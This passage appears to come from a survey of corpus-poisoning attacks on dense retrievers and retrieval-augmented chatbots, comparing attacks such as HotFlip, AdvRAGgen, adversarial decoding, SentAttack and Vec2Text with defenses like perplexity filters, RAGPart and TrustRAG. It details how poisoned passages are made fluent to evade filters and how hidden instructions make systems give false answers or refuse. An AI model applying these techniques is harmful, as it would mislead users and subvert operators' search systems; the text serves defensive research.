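Perplexity is averaged over the whole passage, so a short garbled trigger has little effect on a long document's score. If an attacker adds ten tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 to 200 ordinary words with a perplexity of 20, the passage's perplexity rises only to about 26. This may be why short edits are hard to detect. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), the attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but most of them were still not among the 100 highest-perplexity documents in collections of about 50,000. Measuring perplexity over short stretches would expose a garbled trigger, but not text that is fluent throughout.

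Repetition can also lower a passage's average perplexity, because the second copy of a sentence is easy for a language model to predict. If the first copy has a perplexity of 400 and the second a perplexity of 2, the two together have a perplexity of √(400 × 2), or about 28. Chang and colleagues compared 100 of their malicious documents with 100 clean ones under GPT-2. The malicious documents had higher perplexity at first, but repeating the malicious text brought them below the clean ones. A rule against repeated sentences would stop this trick.

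### Training a language model to write poison

AdvRAGgen starts from Mistral 7B, an open language model. The attacker gives it a query and an unrelated document and asks for a paraphrase that the retriever will return for that query. At first the model has no information about what the retriever favors, so Pathmanathan and colleagues train it by comparison. The model writes two paraphrases, and the researchers score each one on three measures:

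- similarity in meaning to the original document, so that the attacker's message survives
- similarity to the query in the retriever's embedding space
- a penalty for sharing long sequences of words with the query

Direct preference optimization trains the model to make the better paraphrase in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. The model then writes new pairs, and the process repeats. A penalty became necessary because early versions copied the query into the document.

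The text is fluent because a language model wrote it, even though no term in this training rewards low perplexity. HotFlip's token-by-token search tends to produce nonsense, so fluency requires counteracting that tendency.

AdvRAGgen was trained against Contriever only, then tested on all four retrievers. On Natural Questions, its hit rate was 91% for Contriever, 79% for ANCE, 81% for Multilingual E5 and 70% for GTE Large. HotFlip's passages had a hit rate of only 10% on GTE Large, even though they were crafted separately for each model. AdvRAGgen's wording evidently raises a passage's similarity to the query in other retrievers too. RAGPart and RAGMask still cut its average hit rate to below 10%, so fluency alone does not defeat every retrieval-stage defense.

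### Paraphrasing the documents

An operator could try to disrupt the attack by paraphrasing documents before retrieval. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. It worked well against HotFlip, which depends on exact tokens that a paraphrase does not preserve, but failed against copied queries and AdvRAGgen.

A faithful paraphrase keeps what a passage says. If an advertisement for watches mentions the capital of France, the paraphrase will too, and the retriever will still match it to queries about that capital. A looser paraphrase might drop the mention, but it could also drop details from legitimate documents.

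Paraphrasing also takes a lot of compute. The Natural Questions collection has about 2.7 million documents. If they average 100 words, the model has to write about 270 million words before the first search. Any name or number it changes also becomes an error in the collection.

### Making an optimizer write fluently

Attackers can also make a gradient-based search avoid garbled text. Ben-Tov and Sharif built fluent variants of GASLITE by adding a penalty to its objective:

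maximize over a:  c · g(a) − 0.025 × log perplexity(a)

Under this formula, a tenfold drop in perplexity offsets a loss of about 0.058 in similarity. The attack also considers only tokens that GPT-2 ranks in its most likely 1%. Both models had to use the same tokens, so the researchers trained a copy of GPT-2 with BERT's vocabulary.

In tests on E5 with ten passages per topic, ordinary GASLITE reached the top ten for 70.4% of queries without a filter. The fluent variants kept most of that success after perplexity filtering, which is effective against the ordinary version.

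These poisoned passages are predictable word by word but make little sense. One passage about Harry Potter includes the sentence "He is a fire lizard (Lionel rabbit)." A person would notice the nonsense at once, and a more capable language model might too.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested a readability check in *Adversarial Decoding*. They used GPT-4o to rate each passage from 0 to 5 and rejected anything below 2, a cutoff that 97% of MS MARCO documents pass. They compared BEAST, an attack that extends a text with likely words and looks for low perplexity, with their own attack, adversarial decoding. Adversarial decoding works similarly but also uses a small language model to judge whether each partial text is readable, and adds the result to the score.

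| Attack | Caught by perplexity filter | Caught by readability filter | Top-10 hit rate, Contriever | Top-10 hit rate, GTE-Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 40.0% | 81.8% | 67.0% | 41.0% |
| Adversarial decoding | 13.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 41.0% |

The hit rates are for queries that contain a chosen word, such as "Xbox", with three poisoned passages per word. Making the passages readable lowered the hit rate by six points on Contriever but did not lower it on GTE-Qwen2, a retriever built on a language model. The attack needs only the retriever's embeddings, not its weights, and takes under two minutes per passage on one graphics card.

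The readability filter is still an improvement over a perplexity filter. *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning* (2024), by the same researchers, had reported that language models could recognize low-perplexity poison as unnatural. But attackers can optimize against such a filter too, and in this case a small open model was a good enough substitute for GPT-4o.

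### Borrowing sentences from honest documents

Another way to write a fluent poisoned passage is to copy text that already ranks well. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with an attacker who sees only the ten documents that the system returns for each query, not the retriever's weights or scores.

The attacker first builds a substitute retriever. They submit training queries, then submit each returned document as a new query, which expands ten results to as many as a hundred. They then train a BERT model to reproduce the ranking, using documents from the original list as positive examples and those from the expanded lists as negative examples.

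The attacker then gathers documents related to the target query, groups them by their vectors and picks five central ones. Each of the five becomes an addition to the document the attacker wants to promote. Finally, the attack replaces words with close synonyms to minimize

0.4 × (distance to the central document's vector)² + 0.6 × (1 − cosine similarity to the query)

and keeps the best of the five versions.

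Wei and colleagues tried to promote 30 low-ranked documents for each of 300 queries from MS MARCO's document collection. The table shows the share that reached the top ten, by original rank. The mixture consists of ten documents chosen at random from each query's 30.

| Attack | Ranked 101–200 | Ranked 201–1,000 | Below 1,000 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted query words | 37.8% | 27.2% | 15.1% | 23.0% |
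| MCARA | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| SentAttack, added text only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| SentAttack | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% | 36.1% |

On documents initially ranked below 1,000, adding text or substituting synonyms alone succeeds at most 16% of the time, but the full attack, which does both, succeeds 34.9% of the time.

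The size of SentAttack's lead over MCARA is uncertain. It is 15 points when the results for the three groups are averaged, but 4 points on the mixture. If the groups are equally large, the mixture result should be close to the average, as it is for MCARA, but SentAttack averages 47.4% and scores 36.1% on the mixture.

With full access to the retriever's weights, the attack promoted 38.8% of the mixture, only slightly more than the 35.2% promoted by the black-box version in the same test. GPT-4o-mini rated the altered documents 3.77 out of 5 for fluency, and their perplexity averaged 61.3. Both figures come from 32 examples and are close to MCARA's, but without a rating for unaltered documents, it's hard to say how natural the text is.

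Reranking demoted many of these documents. In reranked lists of 100, the altered documents had average positions between 63.5 and 89.7, depending on their original rank. Between 4.9% and 13.5% of them were in the top ten, compared with 10% under random ordering. The reranker therefore appears to have undone most of the attack, although Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against it. The promoted documents were still irrelevant to the query, which a closer reading could reveal.

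### Should a retriever return a false answer?

Reading a passage more closely does not help when the passage is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues use the Berlin example to argue that no retrieval-stage defense can stop false answers. In another of their examples, one document places Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet, and another places it in Spain. Both documents are about the mountain's location, so a retriever that measures relevance should return both. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that such passages "can never be classified as poisons until a generation is made".

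Their argument needs three premises:

1. The retriever ranks passages by relevance alone.
2. A false answer is about as relevant as a true one.
3. Nothing else available at retrieval separates the two.

The first premise is only roughly true of most dense retrievers. DPR, for instance, was trained on passages that contain the correct answer. Such training could teach an encoder to place questions about France's capital slightly closer to "Paris" than to "Berlin". The underlying language model may already associate the right words for famous facts, but it is much less likely to do so for obscure or recent facts, which people most need to look up.

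Even a retriever that prefers the true passage may still return the false one. The difference between their scores is

f(q) · ( g(true) − g(false) )

Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the true and false passages, which differ in a single word, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their vectors are then 0.2 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.2. If the true passage scores 0.90, the false one scores at least 0.70 and stays in the top ten unless ten other passages score higher. Ranking the true passage first is therefore much easier than keeping the false one out of the top ten.

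Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that developers could try to train the retriever with false passages as negative examples. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *RAGuard* and found no consistent reduction in successful attacks, though more data might help. A retriever that learned facts this way would also need retraining whenever the facts changed, and one reason to use retrieval is to avoid depending on facts stored in a model's weights.

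The second premise mostly holds, for ordinary documents as well as poisoned ones. A page that debunks a rumor has to repeat it, and a historian may want documents whose claims are wrong. A search engine that removed every document containing a false statement would fail people looking for either.

The third premise is the weakest, because a defense is limited by the information it uses rather than the stage at which it acts. Generating an answer adds no evidence about France. The language model can reject "Berlin" only by using its own knowledge or the other passages, and an operator could apply either before generation.

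### Signals other than relevance

A retriever could use signals that don't require it to determine whether a statement is true, such as who published the passage, how long it has been in the collection, and whether independent sources agree with it. Web search engines have long combined relevance with evidence about a page's standing, such as the links that PageRank counts.

In the simplest version, the operator adds a trust score to the relevance score:

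score = relevance + λ × trust

In an invented example, the false Berlin passage has a relevance of 0.88 and comes from a new anonymous page with a trust score of 0.2. The tenth honest passage has a relevance of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.7. The honest passage outranks the false one only if λ × 0.5 exceeds 0.08, so the weight on trust, λ, must be greater than 0.16. At that weight, a new anonymous page with the only correct answer would receive the same penalty.

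This system scores passages by their source and doesn't check facts, so it would treat "Paris" and "Berlin" identically if they came from the same page. Its main weakness is that false text on a trusted page gets that page's score, whether an attacker edited the page or its author was wrong. Relying on agreement between passages has a different weakness, since attackers can write several that support each other. *Divide and Doubt* does this with varied wording.

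The argument therefore establishes a narrower limit than Pathmanathan and colleagues claim. A defense that sees only the query and one passage, and has no knowledge of the facts, cannot reliably tell a true answer from an equally well-written false one. This limit applies to both RAGPart and RAGMask.

### What attackers lose by having to write relevant text

A defense that stops garbled and tuned text still limits the attacker, because a relevant passage that looks ordinary is retrieved for fewer queries. In Zhong and colleagues' first experiment, one garbled passage appeared in the results for 84% of Contriever's test queries. SilentRetrieval, by contrast, used a separate passage for each of its 3,452 queries.

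*Adversarial Decoding* makes a more direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues took 20 documents from a misinformation collection and had GPT-4o write questions about each document's topic without seeing the document. They tuned a readable suffix for each document on ten of these questions, then used ten others to measure how often the retriever returned the document with and without the suffix.

| Retriever | Top-10 hit rate, original document | With tuned suffix |
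|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 8.5% | 39.0% |
| GTE | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 18.0% | 48.5% |

A defense that removed the benefit of tuning would cut these hit rates by 58% to 78%, but no one has shown that a defense can do this for readable suffixes. The original documents were also not written to answer the questions, so false passages aimed at particular questions would probably have hit rates higher than 8.5% to 18%.

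Most of the attacker's added work is in placing the passages, since a language model can write a false answer in seconds. An attacker who needs a thousand passages instead of ten has to make a thousand edits or publish a thousand pages, which gives moderators more chances to notice a pattern. The passages also have to discuss the question openly, so readers who know the subject can report them.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A seller who wants a product page to appear in unrelated searches needs to tune the text, because an honest description of the product wouldn't be relevant to those searches. Someone who wants a chatbot to give one false answer to one question may lose almost nothing by skipping this step. In Zou and colleagues' tests, fluent false passages produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time even when they didn't include a copy of the question.

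## Do defenses hold against attack methods they were not built for?

Researchers have tested most defenses against corpus poisoning on only a few attacks, often the ones the defenses were designed to stop. Tests with other attacks show that a filter for one trait, such as garbled text, catches almost no poisoned passages that lack that trait. In the broadest comparison so far, only one of seven defenses held against all 13 attacks, and it often discarded genuine passages too.

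### What a fair test includes

A poison hit rate shows only what one attack achieved against a defense. An attacker can choose any method, so

worst possible hit rate ≥ highest hit rate among the attacks tried

Trying another attack can raise this estimate of the danger but never lower it. An average over several attacks says little about the worst case, because an attacker would pick the best one. Three kinds of attack bring the estimate closer to the truth:

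- **An attack from another family**, which the designers did not use to build the defense or choose its settings. It can reveal that a defense depends on a quirk of the original attack.
- **A stronger optimizer with the same goal.** A defense may look good only because the search for words stopped too early.
- **An adaptive attack on the whole defended system**, including any filter or reranker.

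Attacks can also get stronger with more optimization steps. In their 2025 reproduction of HotFlip, Li and colleagues ran the attack on Contriever-ms for up to 20,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000, and it generally kept improving. Results also vary between runs, so a single unlucky run could make a useless defense look effective. With one passage on Natural Questions, their faster version of HotFlip had an average hit rate of 44.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points.

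Testing a retrained model with old poisoned passages can greatly overstate its robustness. Contriever-ms is a version of Contriever that had further training but saw no poisoned examples. When Li and colleagues crafted fifty new passages against Contriever-ms, at least one reached the top 20 for about 95% of Natural Questions queries. Passages made for Contriever almost never work on Contriever-ms, so a test with only those passages would wrongly suggest that ordinary training had almost eliminated the attack.

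Li and colleagues also tested whether passages transfer between seven retrievers, including two that Zhong and colleagues had not tested, TAS-B and Dragon+. They crafted 10 or 50 passages against one retriever and inserted them into a collection searched by another. Most of the hit rates were 0.0%, so almost any change of weights can defeat HotFlip passages crafted before the change, whether or not it makes the model harder to poison with new ones.

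### A better search for the same kind of text

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) introduces AGGD, an attack that has the same objective as HotFlip but chooses candidate edits differently. For a 30-token passage, HotFlip picks one position at random and tries the 150 replacements ranked highest by gradient there. AGGD tries the five highest-ranked replacements at each of the 30 positions, also 150 in total. If none of them helps, AGGD tries the next five at each position, whereas HotFlip may search the same position again.

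The best replacement is most likely to be near the top of each gradient-ranked list. Su and colleagues found that the candidate ranked first was the best replacement 9% of the time, and that the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. In a test on Contriever, AGGD's candidates included the best available edit more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

The table shows top-20 hit rates for one passage. The "random" columns give the results when the search chose its candidates without a gradient.

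| Retriever | Natural Questions, random | HotFlip | AGGD | MS MARCO, random | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 66.9% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Contriever-ms | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% | 14.0% | 22.7% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% | 49.4% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| DPR-mul | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| DPR-nq | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

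These rates are high because Su and colleagues searched a sample of only 10,000 passages. In the full Natural Questions collection, one HotFlip passage had reached 1% of ANCE's queries. The optimizers can still be compared. Testing with HotFlip alone would considerably understate the danger to ANCE, but the choice of optimizer made little difference for DPR.

HotFlip sometimes outperforms AGGD. When Su and colleagues inserted passages crafted for Contriever on Natural Questions into five other collections, HotFlip's passages had the higher average hit rate in four. A study should therefore run several optimizers and report the best attack result for each model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that AGGD's text is often incoherent and easy to filter, and a defense can exploit the same weakness in HotFlip.

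### Turning a vector back into text

Vec2Text replaces the word-by-word search with a trained text generator. One model drafts a text from a vector, and a second repeatedly compares the draft's vector with the target and corrects the draft. Training requires only pairs of texts and their vectors, which an attacker can buy from a commercial embedding service. *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) used Vec2Text for poisoning by giving it the centroid of each group of queries.

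Training took about five days on one high-end graphics card. After that, each passage took five seconds, compared with about two hours for HotFlip. The table gives top-20 hit rates for the retriever GTR-base on Natural Questions. The last column shows the results when the researchers put the centroids themselves into the index, as in Ben-Tov and Sharif's perfect attack.

| Passages | HotFlip | Vec2Text | Centroid vectors |
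|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | too slow to run | 9.1% | 62.0% |
| 1,000 | too slow to run | 33.5% | 87.3% |

Vec2Text produces weak passages, but an attacker can compensate by generating many of them. At five seconds each, a thousand passages take less than an hour and a half. HotFlip has since become much faster, so its speed is now a less severe limit.

The passages also look different from HotFlip's strings of unrelated words. One reads "when does the 7 episode season of the new two come out", which resembles a muddled search query. A perplexity filter tuned to HotFlip could easily miss it. A cross-encoder might do better, because a question doesn't answer another question, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test one.

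They did test ways to stop Vec2Text from reconstructing private documents from stored vectors. Compressing the vectors, adding noise to them, or multiplying them by a secret number each cut the share of DPR passages it recovered exactly from 31.9% to zero. None of these tests involved poisoning, and the secret number cannot help there. If the operator multiplies every vector by c, then

(c × f(q)) · (c × g(p)) = c² × f(q) · g(p)

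With the researchers' value of −2.6, every score is 6.76 times as large and the ranking stays the same. An attacker can prepare the passage with another account or a public copy of the model, and it will rank exactly as it would without the secret number. Compression and noise probably help little either, because an operator would choose settings that barely change the ranking.

### Attacks built for another kind of model

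A weak attack can make any retriever look robust, and attacks designed for rerankers were weak against dense retrievers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, tried to move low-ranked web documents into the top 100. Their attacker could see only the final ranking from a retriever followed by a reranker, and trained a substitute retriever to imitate it.

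The MCARA paper compares its attack with term spamming and with PRADA and PAT, two attacks designed for rerankers. The table shows results for documents of mixed initial rank. The detection rate is for a spam detector at its strictest setting. Unaltered documents had an average perplexity of 43.1.

| Attack | Documents reaching the top 100 | Spam detection rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 43.1% | 46.0% | 62.2 |
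| PRADA | 50.9% | 53.1% | 86.3 |
| Term spamming | 61.1% | 90.1% | 110.6 |
| MCARA | 69.9% | 44.1% | 58.1 |

Term spamming beat both reranker attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the models, since an attack on a reranker selects words that interact with the query, while an attack on a dense retriever has to move the document's vector.

MCARA does this with the kind of contrastive loss that developers use to train retrievers. It sorts the documents in the current results into a few groups and finds each group's center, vᵢ. It also finds the target document's nearest neighbors outside the results, uⱼ. If wᵢ is the part of the document's representation that corresponds to group i, the attack lowers

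loss = −Σ log [ exp(wᵢ · vᵢ / 0.1) / ( exp(wᵢ · vᵢ / 0.1) + Σ exp(wᵢ · uⱼ / 0.1) ) ]

which pulls the document toward the results and away from its old neighbors. MCARA then replaces up to 50 influential words with synonyms that keep each sentence fairly predictable.

MCARA's documents contain few of the traces that filters look for. Five annotators judged 82% of a sample of them to be unaltered, compared with 85% of documents that really were unaltered and 6% of those altered by term spamming. The spam detector's 44.1% rate is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues give no rate for unaltered documents at that setting.

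A retriever that withstands PRADA and PAT may be resisting attacks meant for a different kind of model. Term spamming takes so little effort that every test of a retriever should include it.

### Hiding a document instead of promoting one

Some attacks leave no poisoned passage in the results for a defense to find. *Someone Hid It* (2026) adds ten tokens to a genuine document so that retrievers built on large language models stop returning it. The attacker knows neither the queries nor the retriever. A language model writes likely queries, and an optimizer then works toward

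minimize over d′:  max over x:  similarity(d′, x)

where d′ is the altered document and x is a query on its subject. It alternates between editing the queries to bring them closer to the document and editing the ten tokens to move the document away from the closest query. All of this happens on a substitute model.

The researchers attacked the relevant documents for queries in four subjects. Average recall@50 fell from 0.442 to 0.375 for a retriever based on Qwen1.5, and from 0.419 to 0.399 for EmbeddingGemma. It barely changed for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, falling from 0.333 to 0.329. That model is not robust to every attack, though, since GASLITE's passages reached its top ten results for 43% of queries on known topics.

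If an attack keeps a relevant document off the shortlist, a reranker cannot restore it, and filters that inspect retrieved passages have nothing to remove. The poison hit rate doesn't reflect the attack either, so an operator would have to monitor whether known relevant documents are still retrieved.

The method is much less convincing for promoting a document. When the researchers reversed its objective for one randomly chosen document, that document's recall@50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

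### Thirteen attacks against seven defenses

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest comparison of defenses. Seven of its 13 attacks are meant to produce a false answer, three to make the system refuse a question, and three to cause refusals only when the question contains a trigger phrase. By default, the system retrieved passages using Contriever with cosine similarity and gave the top five to GPT-4o-mini. Each kind of attack had 100 target questions per dataset.

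Paraphrasing the question, filtering by perplexity and filtering by norm act on the search or the collection. Three other defenses act only after retrieval. InstructRAG has the language model explain how the passages support its answer, RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and combines the results, and AstuteRAG merges the passages with the model's internal knowledge. TrustRAG, one of the cluster filters that *Divide and Doubt* attacked, also uses that knowledge.

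The table shows answer attack success on Natural Questions for seven of the attacks. For the last three, success means a refusal. The table omits the norm filter, which changed almost nothing.

| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing | Perplexity filter | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 31% | 58% | 5% |
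| AGGD | 51% | 60% | 50% | 42% | 23% | 46% | 4% |
| Hidden instruction | 94% | 93% | 94% | 41% | 28% | 42% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 83% | 89% | 62% | 26% | 69% | 4% |
| Hidden instruction to refuse | 85% | 88% | 85% | 7% | 53% | 8% | 1% |
| Text written to cause a refusal | 87% | 97% | 88% | 0% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| AgentPoison, with a trigger | 99% | 48% | 100% | 4% | 49% | 8% | 2% |

The perplexity filter failed against all of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the perplexity of genuine texts from many sources varies too much for one threshold to work. Paraphrasing had a clear benefit only against AgentPoison, probably because it often removed the trigger phrase. It also made some attacks more successful.

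InstructRAG and RobustRAG have nearly the same average over all 13 attacks, 29% and 27%. InstructRAG stops most refusals but lets many false answers through. RobustRAG does better on false answers but still allows about half of the refusals caused by hidden instructions. Testing only one of these attack goals would therefore give the wrong ranking for the other.

TrustRAG held every attack's success rate to 6% or less. But it correctly answered only 68% to 72% of the questions in the false-answer tests, compared with 82% for the unprotected system without poison. In its logs, it often removed all five passages even when all were genuine, so the language model had to answer from memory. A defense that discards every passage would block any poisoning attack, so a test on new attacks means little unless clean accuracy is also measured.

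The benchmark ran the same attacks against every defense, so it provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to a defense. It may also understate how effective the existing attacks can be. In its main tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote PoisonedRAG's false passages. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, the attack's success rate without a defense rose from 62% to 84%, although the passages were retrieved about as often. A better writing model can strengthen attacks that use fluent passages, just as a better optimizer can strengthen those that use garbled ones. For this dataset, using GPT-4.1 cost about $96 rather than $10.

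Zhang and colleagues also found that adding correct passages weakened every kind of attack. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% when they added five correct passages for each target question, and to 3% when they added thirty. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, which is designed to make each poisoned passage effective by itself, fell from 88% to 50% with five and 20% with thirty. This is an optimistic estimate of what a richer collection can do, because the researchers knew the target questions and put a copy of the question at the front of each correct passage, as the attacker does.

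### Training on one attack and facing another

No published study seems to have trained a dense retriever on one kind of inserted poison and then tested it on another. The preliminary experiment by Li and Lupart appears to cover only their own attack. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' comparison of counterfactual training with PIAT. PIAT used training examples from the attacks, yet it had only a small lead on two of the four. Training on examples of an attack may therefore help only a little, but the two methods differ in other ways and neither was tested on inserted passages.

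The table lists the main defenses. "Untested" means that no published result seems to exist.

| Defense | Attacks from other families | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a dense retriever | Untested | Unclear whether the test used new passages |
| Counterfactual training | Yes, but only edits to existing documents | Untested |
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Yes; average hit rates stayed below 10% | Untested |
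| ProGRank | Yes, but only attacks on known questions | Yes; answer attack success stayed below 5%, hit rate unknown |
| Norm filter | Yes; almost no effect with cosine similarity | Yes; hit rate of 9.6% on known topics |
| Perplexity filter | Yes; almost no effect | Yes; fluent attacks kept most of their success |
| Cross-encoder reranker | Yes; fluent passages often survived | Yes; hit rate of 79.4% for SilentRetrieval |
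| Hybrid search | Yes; copied questions got through | Yes; both planted documents appeared every time in *Semantic Chameleon* |
| Query paraphrasing | Yes; little effect on most attacks | Yes; passages written for many wordings usually survived |
| TrustRAG | Yes; answer attack success of at most 6% on Natural Questions | Yes; 29% to 36% for *Divide and Doubt* |

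## How much retrieval quality does robustness cost?

Some defenses have not reduced ordinary search quality, while the most damaging eliminated about two thirds of a retriever's successful searches. Rerankers and some kinds of adversarial training slightly improved results on clean data, while RAGPart cut the share of queries for which ANCE found a relevant document from 55% to 18%. Some studies measure quality only by a language model's answers, and others don't report results on clean data.

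### How studies measure quality on clean data

Most studies use MS MARCO, Natural Questions or BEIR, a collection of 18 datasets that tests retrievers on subjects outside their training data. Li, Lupart and colleagues report an average of 1.1 relevant passages per query for MS MARCO, 1.2 for Natural Questions, 2.6 for FiQA and 95.4 for TREC DL 2019, which has only 43 queries.

The usual measures are recall, MRR and nDCG@10. When relevance is a matter of yes or no, nDCG@10 gives a relevant passage at rank i a credit of 1 / log₂(i + 1). Suppose a query has two relevant passages. The best ranking puts them first and second, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and nDCG@10 is the actual total divided by this one. In this invented example, a defense moves one of them from rank 1 to rank 3:

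| | Ranks of relevant passages | Total credit | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 and 4 | 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| With defense | 3 and 4 | 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 |

Recall doesn't reflect the change, because both passages are still in the top ten. Clean success, the measure in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, doesn't reflect it either. A language model that reads all ten passages may not be affected, but a person who opens only the first result would be.

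### Why a defense can make ordinary search worse

Smoothing makes small differences between passages harder to detect. Suppose two passages score 0.80 and 0.60, and the whole difference depends on one word. If replacing that word makes the passages score the same in half of the random copies, the gap between their average scores shrinks to 0.10. That gap is barely reliable, because CertDR allows for a sampling error of 0.086.

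In the PIAT study, Liu and colleagues applied CertDR to three rerankers. MRR@10 on clean data fell by 16% for BERT, 14% for PROP (a model pretrained for ranking) and 26% for ConvKNRM, an older neural reranker. ConvKNRM fell to 0.182, slightly below BM25's 0.187 without a reranker.

Filters and penalties also remove or demote honest passages. If a filter wrongly removes each honest passage 10% of the time, a query with one relevant passage has a 10% chance of losing it. A query with three has only a 0.1% chance of losing all of them, if the errors are independent. The same filter would therefore look worse on Natural Questions, which has fewer relevant passages per query, than on TREC DL 2019.

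Kumar and colleagues found that RAGuard's filter, which removes one passage per query, lowered recall. With 30% of the data poisoned, the retrained retriever's recall@5 was 0.318 without the filter and 0.274 with it.

As a defense gets stricter, each added point of safety can reduce retrieval quality by more. *RAGPart & RAGMask* also tests a stricter version of RAGPart's vote that keeps only documents appearing in all ten result lists. On FiQA, averaged over the four retrievers, the stricter vote lowered AdvRAGgen's hit rate from about 9% to 3%. Clean success fell from 39% to 22%, compared with 59% for the undefended retrievers.

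### Why the cost is avoidable in some cases

Training a retriever on adversarial passages can also improve its performance on ordinary queries, because a wrong passage that scores almost as high as the right one forces the retriever to learn a finer distinction.

RAGuard's retraining is the best example of hardening that also improves clean retrieval, because Kumar and colleagues compared the retrained MiniLM with a version fine-tuned only on randomly chosen wrong answers. Both models had extra training, so the false rewrites used in RAGuard's retraining probably account for the gain in clean recall@5, from 0.282 to 0.301. SimLM's tiny gain in the experiment by Li, Lupart and colleagues is weaker evidence, because they had no control model with the same amount of ordinary training.

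The form of the loss also matters. In the PIAT study, plain adversarial training lowered clean MRR@10 for all three rerankers, while PIAT's best version raised it (from 0.383 to 0.391 for BERT). Liu and colleagues attribute this to PIAT's use of many unlabeled documents. They also varied λ, the weight on ordinary ranking, from 0.2 to 0.8. Very high values reduced robustness considerably for a marginal gain in clean quality, and very low values did the reverse.

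### The defenses side by side

The table gives one main result for each defense or combination. For RAGPart and RAGMask, it shows the result against AdvRAGgen, the strongest attack on Contriever in their Natural Questions tests. Cells are empty where there is no comparable figure.

| Defense | Tested on | Poison measure, before → after | Clean measure, before → after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
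| Adversarial training | SimLM; six datasets; 58,000 to 8.8 million passages | Attack success down 7.9% (relative) | nDCG@10: 0.494 → 0.496 | About 2 minutes for each of 7,000 training passages |
| RAGuard, retraining only | MiniLM; Natural Questions; 1,000 samples | Attack success, four poisoning levels pooled: 5.3% → 7.0% | Recall@5: 0.282 → 0.301 | |
| PIAT | BERT reranker; MS MARCO; top 100 of 8.8 million | Altered passages that rose: 92.1% → 36.1% | MRR@10: 0.383 → 0.389 | About a million altered training passages |
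| CertDR | Same as PIAT | Altered passages that rose: 92.1% → 56.9% (certified queries only) | MRR@10: 0.383 → 0.320 | |
| Counterfactual training | DPR; MS MARCO documents | Loss in finding the key passage under MCARA: 10.4% → 8.0% | MRR@10: 0.277 → 0.280 | |
| RAGPart | Contriever; Natural Questions; 2.7 million | Hit rate: 91% → 6% | Clean success: 78% → 54% | Ten vectors per document |
| RAGMask | Same as RAGPart | Hit rate: 91% → 8% | Clean success: 78% → 69% | One encoder run per masked stretch |
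| ProGRank | Three retrievers; HotpotQA; 50 clean passages per query | Answer attack success: 88.2% → 1.1% | Answer F1: 0.440 → 0.304 | 4.7 seconds per query for the whole system |
| GRADA | HotpotQA; 10 candidates per question | Answer attack success: 59.0% → 10.0% | Correct answers: 64.3% → 50.0% | 0.05 seconds per query |
| MiniLM reranker, PoisonedRAG | Contriever; Natural Questions; 100 candidates | Poisoned share of top 5: 91.4% → 23.7% | Correct answers: 33.4% → 37.4% | |
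| MiniLM-L6 reranker, SilentRetrieval | Contriever; Natural Questions; 361,000 | Top-10 hit rate: 84.6% → 73.2% | | 0.12 seconds per query |
| Hybrid search and MiniLM-L6, SilentRetrieval | Same as the row above | Top-10 hit rate: 84.6% → 67.3% | | 0.12 seconds per query for the reranker |
| Query paraphrasing | Contriever; Natural Questions; 2.7 million | Poisoned share of top 5: 96% → 83% | | One language model call |
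| ShieldRAG | Contriever; Natural Questions | Answer attack success: 64% → 5% | Correct answers, with another language model: 72% → 82% | 1.7 seconds per query |

Defenses that retrain a model lose almost no retrieval quality on clean data, but none has been shown to stop many poisoned passages. RAGPart, ProGRank and GRADA block far more, but the table shows a large loss on clean data for each. An ordinary reranker is the main exception to this tradeoff, though fluent poisoned passages often get past it.

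A defense can require more storage as well as more time. An index of 768-number vectors for Natural Questions takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. With RAGPart's ten vectors per document, it would take about 82 gigabytes.

### Clean answers and speed in the ProGRank tests

Yin and colleagues ran four defenses on the same candidates with the same language models, which makes the results easier to compare. They measured answer quality without poisoned passages. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, exact match requires the whole answer to be the same, and ROUGE-L is higher when the two share longer sequences of words. The ± figures show the spread of the results.

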